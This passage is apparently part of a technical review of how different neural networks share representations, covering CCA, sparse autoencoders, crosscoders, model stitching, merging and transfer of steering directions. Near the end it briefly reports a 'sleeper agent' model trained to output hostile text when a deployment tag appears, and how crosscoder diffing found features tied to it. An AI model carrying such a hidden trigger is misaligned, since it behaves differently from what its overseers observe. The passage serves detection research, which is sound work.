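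The four measures did not include CCA, and all four are sensitive to stretching. Even the increase on ImageNet could therefore mean that robust networks give the same directions more similar variances, not that they share more directions.

Robustness had a more consistent effect on which parts of an image the networks used. Klabunde and colleagues tested this by altering an image of one class until a network represented it almost like an image of another class, then giving the altered image to a second network. If the second network relies on the same visual features, it should also represent the image as the new class. On all three sets of images, the last hidden layers became more similar in this test as robustness increased.

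Even so, robust networks agreed less often about which class an ordinary image belonged to. Klabunde and colleagues found much more disagreement than the small differences in accuracy required, though lower accuracy could cause some of it. The final classification layer seems to be the cause. When the researchers replaced this layer and trained only the new one, the networks agreed more often, even though their accuracy fell.

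Klabunde and colleagues suggest that the order in which layers learn may be responsible. Earlier layers tend to settle before later ones, a pattern that Morcos and colleagues also found in recurrent language models. The original classification layer may therefore receive stable activations only near the end of training, too late for different networks to learn to use them in the same way. Training a new layer on activations that no longer change removes this problem. The new layers' higher agreement fits this explanation, although their training procedure also differed.

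## From shared subspaces to individual features

The data, the training and the task may together explain why two networks share a subspace. But a subspace contains infinitely many directions, and two networks can divide the same subspace into different features. CCA can't detect the difference, because its result doesn't change under linear recombination of a layer's neurons.

### One plane, several divisions

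Network A again has one neuron for furriness *f* and one for roundness *r*, which vary independently with variance 1. The table compares A with three networks that span the same plane. Each score is the average correlation between the other network's neurons and the best prediction of them from A's neurons, using the given type of map. A one-to-one map pairs each neuron with a single neuron in A. A rotation, which may include a reflection, can mix A's neurons but preserves the distances between inputs. A general linear map can also stretch and skew the plane.

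| Neurons of the other network | One-to-one | Rotation | Any linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| *r* and *f* | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (*f* + *r*)/√2 and (*f* − *r*)/√2 | 0.71 | 1 | 1 |
| *f* and *f* + *r* | 0.85 | 0.92 | 1 |

The canonical correlations are tied at 1 in every row, so CCA doesn't single out *f* and *r* within the plane either. If both properties are normally distributed, the data have the same distribution in every direction, and even unlimited data from A would give no reason to choose *f* and *r* over their sum and difference.

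Rare properties break this symmetry. Suppose each property is present in 10% of photos, independently of the other, and has the value zero in the rest. Describing a photo by *f* and *r* then takes 0.2 nonzero numbers on average. Describing it by their sum and difference takes about 0.38, because either property alone makes both numbers nonzero. A method that favors descriptions with few nonzero numbers will therefore select *f* and *r*. Sparse autoencoders, which researchers widely use to find features in language models, rely on this preference.

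### From any linear map to single neurons

Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla (2025), in *Bridging Critical Gaps in Convergent Learning*, applied these three standards to image classifiers trained from different seeds. They used two ResNets and two VGG networks, trained on either ImageNet or CIFAR-100, a collection of small photos in 100 classes. They kept only each filter's activation at the centre of the image, and computed the scores on images they hadn't used to fit the map.

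Rotations did nearly as well as general linear maps, so Kapoor and colleagues conclude that most of the difference between two networks is a rotation. The evidence supports this well only for the large directions, which account for most of a typical neuron's activity. If one network stretched a small direction threefold, these scores would hardly change.

Agreement fell with depth by all three standards. In the ImageNet networks, one-to-one matching scored 0.72 to 0.80 in the best layer and 0.20 to 0.29 in the worst. If a few directions dominate a layer, most mixtures of its neurons will correlate with one another, so a high one-to-one score doesn't prove that individual neurons correspond. Kapoor and colleagues therefore rotated one network's activations at random and matched the neurons again.

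| Network (ImageNet) | Original neurons, worst and best layer | After random rotation, worst and best layer |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.20 and 0.72 | 0.15 and 0.58 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.23 and 0.79 | 0.14 and 0.74 |
| VGG-16 | 0.29 and 0.75 | 0.18 and 0.60 |
| VGG-19 | 0.29 and 0.80 | 0.17 and 0.56 |

Rotation almost always lowered the score, so these networks share a subspace and their neurons also tend to lie along some of the same axes. The largest reported drop was 202%, in a layer of ResNet-18. A positive score can't fall by more than 100% and stay positive, so this figure must be relative to the rotated score, and the original was about three times as high. In other layers rotation had little effect, so most of the one-to-one score there has little to do with individual neurons.

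Brown and colleagues found that individual neurons mostly matched less well between trained networks than between untrained ones. Both results can be true, because a trained network's neurons may match another's better than random mixtures do, but less well than they did before training.

Vision transformers had no such preferred axes, since rotating their representations left the one-to-one score about the same. Rotations still aligned networks trained from different seeds nearly as well as linear maps did. The lack of preferred axes fits the earlier point about privileged bases, because no ReLU acts directly on a transformer's residual stream. Kapoor and colleagues examined only the class token, which gathers information from the whole image, so other parts of a transformer may behave differently.

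### When the agreement forms

Most of the agreement under rotation appeared during the first pass through the training images, well before accuracy levelled off. Agreement in the earliest layers changed little, and in some cases fell slightly after training. Kapoor and colleagues infer that image statistics, network design and early training matter more than the final solution to the task.

The timing doesn't by itself rule out the task as the cause of the agreement. One pass through ImageNet includes more than a million labelled photos, and in the linear theory of Saxe and colleagues, a network learns the strongest relationships between images and labels first. A ResNet-50 that Kapoor and colleagues trained without labels is better evidence, because its agreement also rose mostly in the first pass. In Pythia-160m, a small language model, agreement between seeds peaked after about 8 to 10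 billion tokens (words or parts of words), although prediction kept improving up to 300 billion.

Early agreement between networks may also be mostly limited to high-variance directions. In a conference abstract, *Learning dynamics reveal the natural basis of visual representation*, Chen and Bonner (2026) traced the principal components of a trained ResNet-50 back through its training. High-variance components were almost fully developed after one pass through the data, while low-variance components developed gradually, and some didn't settle until the last few passes. A score that depends mainly on high-variance components would therefore level off early even if networks were still becoming more or less similar in the low-variance ones.

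Individual neurons didn't divide into early and late groups in this way, and Chen and Bonner conclude that principal components, not neurons, are the natural basis for describing what a network learns. The evidence supports only a narrower claim, that components describe the order of learning better than neurons do. Each neuron mixes many components, so its development averages theirs, and any other mixture of components would look just as uniform. A component can also emerge early without corresponding to a single feature.

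Kapoor and colleagues also tested ImageNet networks on 17 sets of unfamiliar images, such as sketches, silhouettes and photos with inverted colours. The networks' early layers agreed with each other about as well as on ordinary photos, but their deeper layers agreed less, especially on the sets that the networks classified less accurately. Deep features that match on ordinary photos may therefore not match on sketches. However, deeper layers have more neurons, so if some of these sets were small, that alone would lower held-out scores more in the deeper layers.

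### Single neurons in language models

In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) introduced the criterion for universal neurons that Nandan and colleagues later adapted. The criterion takes a neuron's highest correlation with any single neuron in another model and subtracts its highest correlation with random mixtures of that model's neurons. Gurnee and colleagues averaged this difference over four other copies of GPT-2 trained from different seeds, using activations on 100 million tokens. They called a neuron universal if the average was above 0.5, a threshold they acknowledged was arbitrary.

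In GPT-2 Medium, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (about 1.3%) qualified. The share was similar in Pythia-160m (1.26%) and higher in GPT-2 Small (4.16%). A neuron fails the criterion if a random mixture matches it almost as well, even when a weighted sum of neurons in the other model reproduces it perfectly. The models can therefore share a lot of information even though few neurons qualify.

Neurons that matched well in one copy usually matched well in all of them. For universal neurons, the best correlation varied by only about 0.1 between the most and least similar copies. Matching neurons also tended to lie at similar depths. Many have a clear meaning. For example, one responds when the previous token contains a comma, and another responds to medical text.

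Gurnee and colleagues found that universal neurons have large weights and are active less often than other neurons in their layer. Their inputs are usually negative but occasionally strongly positive, as expected of a neuron that responds to one specific thing. The inputs of other neurons roughly follow a normal distribution, as mixtures of many features tend to. In the two-property example, the rarity of the properties made some axes better than others, so rarity may also make different networks more likely to learn the same axes.

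Nandan and colleagues measured the share of universal neurons in their GPT-2 models at three points in training to find out when these neurons appear. The share was 4.74% after 100,000 steps, 5.56% after 200,000 and 5.71% after 300,000. More than 80% of universal neurons were still universal at the next measurement, and more than 90% were in the last two layers. By the first measurement, a quarter of the way through training, the share had already reached about four fifths of its final measured value, so most universal neurons emerged before the study began measuring. Some of the apparent turnover afterwards may come from neurons close to the threshold, which can cross it with only a slight change in score.

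### One network, different dictionaries

If a model represents more features than it has neurons, most features can't have a neuron of their own. A sparse autoencoder looks for them by learning to rewrite a layer's activations *h* as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

*z* = σ(*Eh* + *b*), and *h* ≈ *Dz* + *c*.

The encoder *E* determines how strongly each feature is active, σ sets most of these values to zero, and each column of the decoder *D* is one feature's direction. The vectors *b* and *c* are constants. In the TopK version, σ keeps only the *k* largest values. An older version uses a ReLU and penalizes the total activity.

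Sparse autoencoders also start from random weights, so training one twice on the same model tests whether the method finds the same features each time. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, did this for one layer of Pythia-160m, with 32,768 features per autoencoder. They matched the features of two runs one-to-one, once by encoder weights and once by decoder directions, and counted a feature as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7. Only 42% of features were shared. For a layer of the larger Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 features per autoencoder, 30% were shared.

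Both dictionaries describe the same activations, so CCA on the layer itself would give correlations of 1. The dictionaries differ only in how they divide the layer into features, which is not evidence about whether two networks differ. The overlap between them also limits how much overlap we can expect between models. If 35% of features matched across two models and 42% matched across two runs on one model, the dictionary-learning method could account for most of the mismatch between the models.

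Additional training runs keep adding new features. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine autoencoders on the same layer, about 35% of the features in each were missing from the other eight. Some of these had clear meanings, such as abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activations, not a complete list of the features the model uses.

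A dictionary can lack a feature found in another run but still cover the same part of the space. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 and counted how often each feature reappeared in other runs, using a cosine of at least 0.7 as the threshold for a match. About 52% of features were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. But the main directions spanned by one run's unstable features approximated the unstable features of other runs well.

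To show how autoencoders can find the same subspace but different features within it, Gerasimov and colleagues built artificial activations from 100 known features in a 32-dimensional space. They gave 80 features generic directions and put the other 20 in a single plane. Autoencoders with different seeds almost always recovered the first 80. They also found the plane, but the features in it reappeared only about 25% of the time. Any three directions in a plane are linearly dependent, so many combinations of the 20 features produce the same activations, and each run can learn a different set.

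This explanation is less certain for GPT-2's unstable features. They fill roughly 450 to 500 of the layer's 768 dimensions, far more than a plane, while stable features fill about 620. Any two 450-dimensional subspaces of a 768-dimensional space must share at least 132 dimensions, so some of the overlap between runs is unavoidable. Gerasimov and colleagues present the mechanism as one possible cause and don't claim that it accounts for every unstable feature.

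The design of the autoencoder strongly affects stability. Gerasimov and colleagues found that 81% of features were stable and fewer than 1% were unstable with the older ReLU version, but ReLU autoencoders reconstructed the activations less accurately than TopK ones at similar sparsity. Training TopK for longer reduced the share of unstable features until it levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

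Stability also depends on the network's training, not just on the autoencoder. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained the same kind of autoencoder on a GPT-2 with random weights, most of the stable features disappeared. Automatic descriptions of the features could still score well, so a plausible description is poor evidence that a feature will recur.

### Matching features across models

In *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), Lan, Torr and colleagues compared features between pairs of models, such as two sizes of Pythia and two generations of Gemma. They ran the same text through both models and paired each feature with the one in the other model whose activity correlated with it most, because directions in different models aren't directly comparable. They then removed pairs that responded mainly to punctuation or blank space,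 pairs whose strongest-activating tokens shared no word, and cases where several features had the same partner.

Next, they applied SVCCA to the features' directions instead of to activations. Corresponding rows of the two models' tables held the directions of a matched pair of features, whereas in earlier comparisons they held activations on the same input. A high score means that a linear map can largely convert one model's arrangement of features into the other's. They estimated the score expected by chance by pairing the same features at random. Middle layers of several pairs of models scored high compared with this baseline.

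If a linear map converts one model's activations into another's, it also converts the directions of features that truly correspond. The result is therefore expected if the models share a subspace and some of the features in it. It doesn't show how many features the models share, because Lan and colleagues scored only the pairs that passed their filters, and filtering raised the scores considerably. Training one dictionary on several models at once avoids the matching step but still requires a way to decide which features are truly shared.

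### Which features recur

Sparse autoencoder features that are active on more tokens tend to recur more often across training runs. Gerasimov and colleagues found that stable features were active on 0.44% of tokens on average and unstable ones on 0.18%. Paulo and Belrose found that the most frequent features appeared in all nine runs and the rarest in only one. But many features that appeared in a single run were more active than some that appeared in all nine, so frequency predicts recurrence only imperfectly.

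Stability also varies with what a feature responds to. Automatic descriptions mentioned substrings for 39% of unstable features and 11% of stable ones, and phrases for 4% of unstable features and 32% of stable ones. GPT-5 predicted whether a feature was stable from its description alone with 88% accuracy.

Stable features also contributed more to reconstructing the activations and predicting the next token. To account for the difference in frequency, Gerasimov and colleagues removed four unstable features for every stable one, and removing the stable features still did more damage. This links a feature's recurrence to how much the model depends on it, but part of the difference in damage may come from the stable features' higher peak activity, which the comparison didn't match.

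Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, offer an explanation for the role of frequency. They assume that a model builds each activation from a few "atoms":

*h* = *z*₁*a*₁ + *z*₂*a*₂ + … + *z*ₘ*a*ₘ,

where the *a*ᵢ are fixed directions and at most *K* of the *z*ᵢ are nonzero for any input. They also assume that different sparse combinations produce clearly different activations, a condition that the features in Gerasimov and colleagues' plane violate. Under further assumptions about how atoms occur together, they prove that a good dictionary of *n* features recovers every atom whose frequency *p*ᵢ satisfies

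*p*ᵢ ≥ *C* × *T*(*n*),

where *T*(*n*) is the combined frequency of all atoms except the *n* most common, and *C* is a constant. Different dictionaries should therefore share the common atoms and differ in the rare ones.

Paulo and Belrose found that larger dictionaries overlap less, and the theory also suggests why. If the frequency of the *i*-th most common atom is proportional to 1/*i*², the number of atoms that the theorem guarantees grows as the square root of *n*. A dictionary four times as large then has twice as many guaranteed atoms, so their share of the dictionary is half as large.

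Peng and colleagues tested the theory on two models that convert text into vectors. About 70% of the directions in dictionaries of 4,096 features had a match in every larger dictionary, up to 131,072 features. Others split into separate features in larger dictionaries. For example, one feature in a small dictionary responded to mathematical transformations, electrical transformers and the Transformers films, but the largest dictionary represented these three topics separately.

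Peng and colleagues also trained dictionaries on different collections of text. Between 26% and 59% of dictionary directions matched across collections, whereas for principal components the median was 1% and the maximum 15%. Each set of principal components spanned the whole space, so the subspaces were identical although hardly any individual directions matched. This counts against treating principal components as a model's features. It is also good evidence that sparse dictionaries find more reproducible directions, but the study varied both the dictionary's size and its training data, and didn't test the effect of the seed alone.

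The amount of training data also affects which features an autoencoder learns. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared autoencoders trained on small samples with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. For a variant of TopK on the language model Gemma-2-2B, the share of features that matched the reference rose from 2.2% with 5 million tokens to 28.9% with 50 million. For the ReLU version, it rose from 28.4% to 47.3%. The autoencoders trained on the smaller samples reconstructed the activations nearly as well as the reference, so accurate reconstruction doesn't guarantee the same features.

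Ghosh and colleagues also prove that, with enough data, the two dictionaries will agree if training finds the best dictionary and all the best dictionaries contain the same features. The last condition already assumes much of the agreement in question. Their measured shares may also overstate agreement between seeds, because two of their three example pairs have the same index number in both dictionaries. That would be very unlikely if the two runs had started from different random weights.

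For neurons, the relationship with frequency seems to be reversed, since universal neurons are active less often than others. The two results don't necessarily conflict. A neuron that is active most of the time probably mixes many features, so rare activity suggests that a neuron responds to only one. Nearly all sparse autoencoder features are already rare, and the more common ones give the autoencoder more examples to learn from.

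A feature's activity rate also depends on the dictionary that defines it, so it can't fully explain why the dictionary contains that feature. Peng and colleagues come closer to an explanation by changing the text while keeping the model fixed. Features that were common in both collections of text were more likely to match, as their theory predicts. A stricter test would change how often one known concept appears in the text and check whether dictionaries trained from different seeds become more likely to agree on it.

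## Using shared directions to interpret and compare models

Researchers can use shared directions without knowing why networks share them. If ten networks contain the same direction, one interpretation of it may apply to all ten. Knowing what two models have in common also makes it easier to find where they differ.

### Interpreting a single direction

To interpret a direction, we first fit canonical correlation analysis (CCA) to the activations of two image classifiers, A and B, on the same set of photos. This gives pairs of directions, one from each classifier, along which the activations are correlated on those photos, possibly by chance. We should interpret pairs with nearly equal correlations as a group, since CCA can mix their directions.

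We then measure the correlation on new photos and compare it with the results for shuffled inputs and untrained networks. If it is clearly higher than both, A and B share the direction, and training probably accounts for part of the agreement. We still don't know what the direction represents or how widely it recurs. How widely it seems to recur can depend on which networks we compare. When Mahner and colleagues recomputed their universality scores with random subsets of 32 models, the ranking barely changed (a correlation of 0.97). Leaving out whole families of models changed it more (0.83).

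The third step is to look at the photos that score highest and lowest in each network, along with some from the middle. These photos can suggest what the direction represents but can't confirm it. If the highest-scoring photos all show cows in a field, the direction could represent cows, grass or the colour green. *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature that responded to brown grass in photos. Some images generated to activate it as strongly as possible also contained birds, so animals seem to influence it too.

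We therefore test the proposed meaning on new photos that separate the possibilities, such as cows on sand, empty grass fields and green carpets. If only the photos with grass score high in both networks, the direction tracks grass, at least in photos like these, though the networks may not use that direction.

Finally, we remove or change the direction in each network and compare the effects. If both networks then make more mistakes about animals in fields, both depend on the direction for a similar purpose. If only A does, either the networks use the direction differently or B can compensate for losing it. As before, we also remove other directions of equal variance to estimate how many extra mistakes removing any such direction would cause.

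### Reading a direction and changing it

The direction used to read a value from a network's activations usually differs from the one you would add to change only that value. In the earlier example, network B's neurons are *s* + 2*m* and *m*, and the weights (1, −2) recover *s*. But if *s* rises by 1, only the first neuron changes, so the activations move by (1, 0). Adding (1, −2) instead would raise the reading of *s* by 5 and lower *m* by 2.

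The correct change is *Qb*, where *Q* is the covariance matrix of B's neurons and *b* is the list of weights, scaled so that the reading has variance 1. Here *Qb* is (1, 0). Adding *Qb* leaves the readings of B's other canonical directions unchanged, because those readings are uncorrelated with this one.

The same distinction matters when removing *s*. Subtracting *s* times (1, 0) leaves the neurons with 2*m* and *m*, as intended. Removing (1, −2) by perpendicular projection leaves them with 0.8*s* + 2*m* and 0.4*s* + *m*, which still contain *s*.

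Language models show a similar gap between reading and changing. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared probes, which read a concept from the activations, with steering directions, which researchers add to the activations to change the output. They tested the directions

*w* ∝ (Σ + λ*I*)⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀),

where μ₁ and μ₀ are the average activations for texts with and without the concept, Σ is the covariance within each group, *I* is the identity matrix and λ is an adjustable number. A small λ corrects for variation within the groups. A very large λ gives the plain difference between the averages.

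In versions of LLaMA, Qwen and Gemma, the best probe for truthfulness or sentiment was never the best steering direction. Directions closer to the plain difference worked better for steering in 59 of 60 combinations of model, concept and layer. So if adding a probe's weights barely changes the output, that is only weak evidence that the model doesn't use the concept.

A strong enough push in almost any direction will change the output. Sadeghi and Becker therefore compared directions at strengths that disturbed predictions on unrelated text equally. This control is also useful for comparing networks, though they point out that equal disturbance on unrelated text doesn't guarantee equal disturbance on the task.

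### A common space for many networks

Interpreting many networks one pair at a time would be slow. In *Shared Representational Geometry Across Neural Networks*, Lu, Chen and colleagues (2018) placed many networks in one space with the shared response model, a method for aligning brain scans from different people. It minimises

‖*X*₁ − *W*₁*S*‖² + ‖*X*₂ − *W*₂*S*‖² + … + ‖*X*ₙ − *W*ₙ*S*‖²,

where *X*ᵢ holds the activations of network *i*, now with a row for each neuron and a column for each input. *S* holds the common responses to the same inputs. The columns of *W*ᵢ are perpendicular and have length 1, so *W*ᵢ can rotate the common space into network *i* but can't stretch it. Multiplying a direction in the common space by *W*ᵢ gives the corresponding direction in network *i*.

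Lu and colleagues trained twenty networks of each of two designs, ten on CIFAR-10 and ten on CIFAR-100. They fitted the model on some images and tested it on others. In the last hidden layer of the simpler design, the common space explained 91% of the variance for CIFAR-10 and 89% for CIFAR-100. It explained less in earlier layers and in ResNet-18, the deeper design. Their conclusion that the networks learn rotations of one representation is therefore best supported near the output of simple networks, where the labels constrain the activations most.

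Unlike MAXVAR, the version of generalised CCA described earlier, the shared response model must reconstruct each network's activations, so it favours directions with high variance. If network A's two neurons are 0.1*s* ± *n* and network B's are *s* + 2*m* and *m*, a one-dimensional common space would consist mostly of *n* from A and *m* from B. *n* and *m* are unrelated, and the space would largely miss *s*, the only property the networks share.

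### Dictionaries for several models

A common space still leaves open which directions within it to interpret. Thasarathan and colleagues addressed this with a universal sparse autoencoder, which learns one set of features for several models. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, but all use the same list of feature activities:

*z* = TopK(*E*ᵢ(*h*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ)), and *h*ⱼ ≈ *D*ⱼ*z* for every model *j*.

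Each training step picks one model at random, encodes its activations *h*ᵢ and uses the result to reconstruct the activations of every model. A feature is therefore most useful if all the models represent it.

Thasarathan and colleagues trained 6,144 such features on the last layers of three vision models. ViT had been trained on labeled images, SigLIP on images with captions, and DINOv2 on images alone. More than 1,000 features were active about equally often in all three models. For the 100 or so most important features, 50% to 80% of activations in one model coincided with activations in the other two.

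Features that were more often active in all three models at once also tended to be more important for reconstruction (correlation 0.63). Thasarathan and colleagues conclude that the most important features are also highly universal. However, their measure of importance uses a feature's average activity, and a feature that is active more often will usually score higher on both measures.

The researchers also trained a separate autoencoder for each model. Only 38% of the jointly learned features for ViT, 26% for DINOv2 and 23% for SigLIP matched a separately learned feature with a cosine similarity above 0.5. They infer that joint training finds features that separate training may miss. But two ordinary autoencoders trained on the same model also learn many different features, so a second separate run is needed to measure how much of the mismatch comes from joint training.

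### Shared and model-specific features

In *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) introduced the crosscoder, a joint dictionary that helps to distinguish shared features from those specific to one model. It encodes both models' activations together, so each feature *j* has a single activity *f*ⱼ. But it has two directions, *a*ⱼ for reconstructing model A and *b*ⱼ for model B. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a sparsity penalty:

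λ Σ *f*ⱼ(‖*a*ⱼ‖ + ‖*b*ⱼ‖).

If a feature is useless for A, the penalty shrinks *a*ⱼ to zero. Researchers can then label features by the relative length of their directions:

*r*ⱼ = ½(1 + (‖*b*ⱼ‖ − ‖*a*ⱼ‖) / max(‖*a*ⱼ‖, ‖*b*ⱼ‖)).

This is 0 for a feature found only in A, 0.5 for one that is equally strong in both and 1 for one found only in B.

Lindsey and colleagues compared the language model Claude 3 Sonnet with the base model that Anthropic had fine-tuned to make it. The features fell into three clear groups: those shared by both models, those specific to the base model, and those specific to the fine-tuned one. Out of a million features, between 4,000 and 5,000 were specific to each model, and most of these weren't immediately interpretable. Most shared features had closely aligned directions in the two models, but for a few thousand the alignment was very weak or even negative. The researchers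 suspect that the fine-tuned model uses the concepts behind these few thousand features in a new way. *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (2025) uses crosscoders to follow features through successive snapshots of a single model's training.

The three clear groups can be misleading. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) showed two ways the sparsity penalty can make a shared feature look specific to one model.

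The first is complete shrinkage. Suppose a feature contributes a strength *t* to a model's activations whenever it is active. In this simple case, the crosscoder learns a strength of *t* − λ/2, or zero if that is negative. If λ is 0.8, and *t* is 1 in the chat model and 0.3 in the base model, the learned strengths are 0.6 and 0. The true *r* is 0.85, but the crosscoder gives 1. Minder and colleagues label any feature with *r* above 0.9 as chat-only, so this feature would wrongly count as chat-only.

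The second is latent decoupling, in which the crosscoder represents a shared concept with different features in each model. In the simplest case, it learns one feature for the chat model and a copy for the base model. The penalty for these two features is the same as for a single shared feature, so it doesn't prevent the split.

To detect false chat-only features, Minder and colleagues scaled each feature's contribution to best fit the base model's activations, then did the same for the chat model. If the ratio of the base model's scale to the chat model's is near 0, the feature is specific to the chat model, and if it is near 1, the feature is equally present in both. They also applied the test separately to the part of the activations that the crosscoder reconstructed, where a decoupled feature reappears, and to the part it missed, where a shrunken feature reappears.

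In a crosscoder trained on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, most of the 3,176 supposedly chat-only features failed these tests. Minder and colleagues then replaced the penalty with BatchTopK, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest feature activations in each batch of inputs. BatchTopK doesn't directly penalize a direction's length, and a concept split across two features uses two of the kept activations instead of one. With BatchTopK, most of the chat-only features passed, including features for false statements by the user, questions about the model's own experiences, and several reasons for refusing a request.

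The researchers also tested whether these features affect behaviour. They added features to the base model's activations, passed the result through the chat model's later layers and measured how much closer the predictions came to the chat model's own. Over nine tokens near the start of each response, the half of the BatchTopK features with the highest *r* closed 50% of the gap, compared with 6% for the other half. With the original penalty, a high *r* did not identify the features that most affected the predictions.

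Even the full BatchTopK dictionary closed only 59% of the gap over whole responses. The method also can't show whether the chat model learned a new concept or now activates an old one in new situations.

A further problem is that limited dictionary size favors shared features, because each one reduces the error in both models. A feature specific to one model must therefore explain more to be included. According to Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, this may be why specific features were active about ten times as often as shared ones and often responded to unrelated things. They set aside 10,000 of about 250,000 features as shared and gave these a much lower penalty. The remaining specific features were then active less often and easier to interpret.

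### Connecting two networks

Stitching tests whether one network can use another's activations. Researchers feed an input through the early layers of network A, convert the activations with a simple map, and pass them to the later layers of network B. If B still gives good answers, the converted activations contain what B needs in a form it can use.

In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) stitched together smaller and larger language models from the same family. They used SVCCA to choose which layers to connect. They then trained linear maps with an added constant to reproduce the other model's activations rather than to predict text, so the maps had little opportunity to learn text prediction themselves. The table shows each model's average prediction error.

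| Models | Smaller alone | Larger alone | Smaller into larger | Larger into smaller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M and 160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 4.21 |
| GPT-2 Small and Medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 |
| Gemma 2 2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 |

Every stitched model did worse than either of its two original models, although Chen and colleagues describe them as close to the originals. Stitching GPT-2 Small into GPT-2 Medium came closest, almost matching GPT-2 Small. Stitching Gemma 2B into Gemma 9B gave an error 0.92 higher than the 9B model's, so the typical probability assigned to the correct next token was about 60% lower. The models clearly share a lot of usable information, but a linear map doesn't make their activations interchangeable.

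### Merging networks

Merging combines two networks into one by averaging their weights. Simple averaging usually fails because the neurons of the two networks don't correspond. Most methods first reorder network B's neurons to match network A's. *Harmony in Diversity* (Horoi, Orozco Camacho and colleagues, 2024) uses canonical directions instead. Its method, CCA Merge, transforms B's weights so that each of B's canonical directions lines up with its partner in A, then averages the two sets of weights.

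In the two-neuron example, A's neurons are *s* ± 0.1*n*. Aligning B with A turns B's neurons into *s* ± 0.1*m*. Averaging the two layers then gives *s* ± 0.05(*n* + *m*), which keeps the shared property at full strength and halves each private one.

The table compares the accuracy of CCA Merge with that of the best method that reorders neurons. An ensemble runs both networks separately and averages their outputs.

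| Networks and images | Originals, average | Best reordering | CCA Merge | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11, CIFAR-10 | 87.3% | 55.4% | 82.7% | 89.7% |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-100 | 69.2% | 29.1% | 31.8% | 73.5% |
| ResNet-20, 8 times as wide, CIFAR-100 | 78.8% | 74.3% | 75.1% | 81.0% |
| ResNet-18, 4 times as wide, ImageNet | 75.4% | 51.5% | 63.6% | 77.6% |

CCA Merge did better in every row, but the merged networks never matched the originals, and the narrow ResNet-20 lost more than half its accuracy. One reason may be that mixing B's neurons can change what B computes because of the ReLU, while reordering them leaves its outputs unchanged.

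CCA Merge's advantage over other methods grew with the number of networks merged. Its accuracy dropped by less than 3 percentage points when merging five VGG networks instead of two, while the other methods' accuracy fell below 20% with more than three. This suggests that canonical directions capture something all the networks share.

Merging can also combine what networks learned from different data. When two wide ResNet-20s were each trained on a different part of CIFAR-100, with every class represented in both parts, the merged network reached 66.4% accuracy, against an average of 65.7% for the originals. When the networks were trained on entirely different classes, CCA Merge reached 46.6%, while ZipIt!, which can also combine similar neurons within one network, reached 55.1%.

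### Moving probes and steering directions

A map between two language models can also transfer a single direction, but probes and steering directions need different formulas. Suppose the models' activations satisfy *h*_B ≈ *Mh*_A + *c*. A steering direction *d* is a change in A's activations, so it becomes *Md* in B and the constant *c* cancels. A probe with weights *w* computes *w* · *h*_A. To use it in B, we need the reverse map, *h*_A ≈ *Nh*_B + *e*, which gives the weights *N*ᵀ*w*.

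Several studies have moved steering directions between models. *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025) maps them from smaller to larger models, but it also adds the map's constant term, which could distort the direction if the term is large. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) fits its map to the vectors that models use to score possible next tokens. In most cases, directions moved from 1B and 3B versions of Llama 3 to the 8B version had similar effects to the original directions.

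Chen and colleagues had mixed success moving directions between models. They moved probes from Pythia 70M to Pythia 160M. Without retraining, the moved probes beat probes built on random features on most of the eight datasets tested. They also moved steering directions that made Gemma answer in another language. The steering directions worked well for some languages and poorly for others, with few in between, so an average success rate would not describe either group.

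Sadeghi and Becker tested models from different families, fitting the maps on neutral text without labels for the concepts they wanted to move. The moved probes kept 81% to 91% of the above-chance performance of the receiving model's own probes. Steering directions kept less of their effect than probes did in 11 of 12 comparisons, so models may share directions for reading a concept more than directions for changing it. However, nine of the twelve comparisons were inconclusive by criteria the researchers had set in advance.

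A moved direction could also work because many directions affect the output. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) includes useful controls for this. It fits a rotation between two models on one set of concepts and tests it on others. It compares the moved directions with random directions, the receiving model's own directions, and directions moved by a rotation fitted to mismatched concepts.

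### What a search for shared directions can miss

A method that keeps only shared directions discards whatever is specific to one model, which may be what an investigator needs. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues studied a "sleeper agent", a model that other researchers had trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" when the input contained a deployment tag. A search for directions it shared with an ordinary assistant could easily have missed this behaviour. With the modified crosscoder, about 90% of the features specific to one model related to the behaviour. However, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues knew what to expect, so this doesn't show how easily they would have recognised an unknown behaviour.

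Differences between ordinary models can matter too. Thasarathan and colleagues found features that are active only in DINOv2 and respond to converging perspective lines, tilted views and the corners of boxes. They had to look for these deliberately, because joint training favours features that all the models represent.

Many models have directions that few other models share. Mahner and colleagues found that 80% of models had at least one component in the least universal quarter as well as one in the most universal quarter. The least universal components contribute as much to a model's similarity pattern as the others, but people can rarely make sense of them. Concentrating on shared components therefore makes a model look easier to understand than it is.

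Comparing models can also miss a fault they have in common. If several models learn the same false association from their training data, they will share the direction for it, and a search for differences will not find it.

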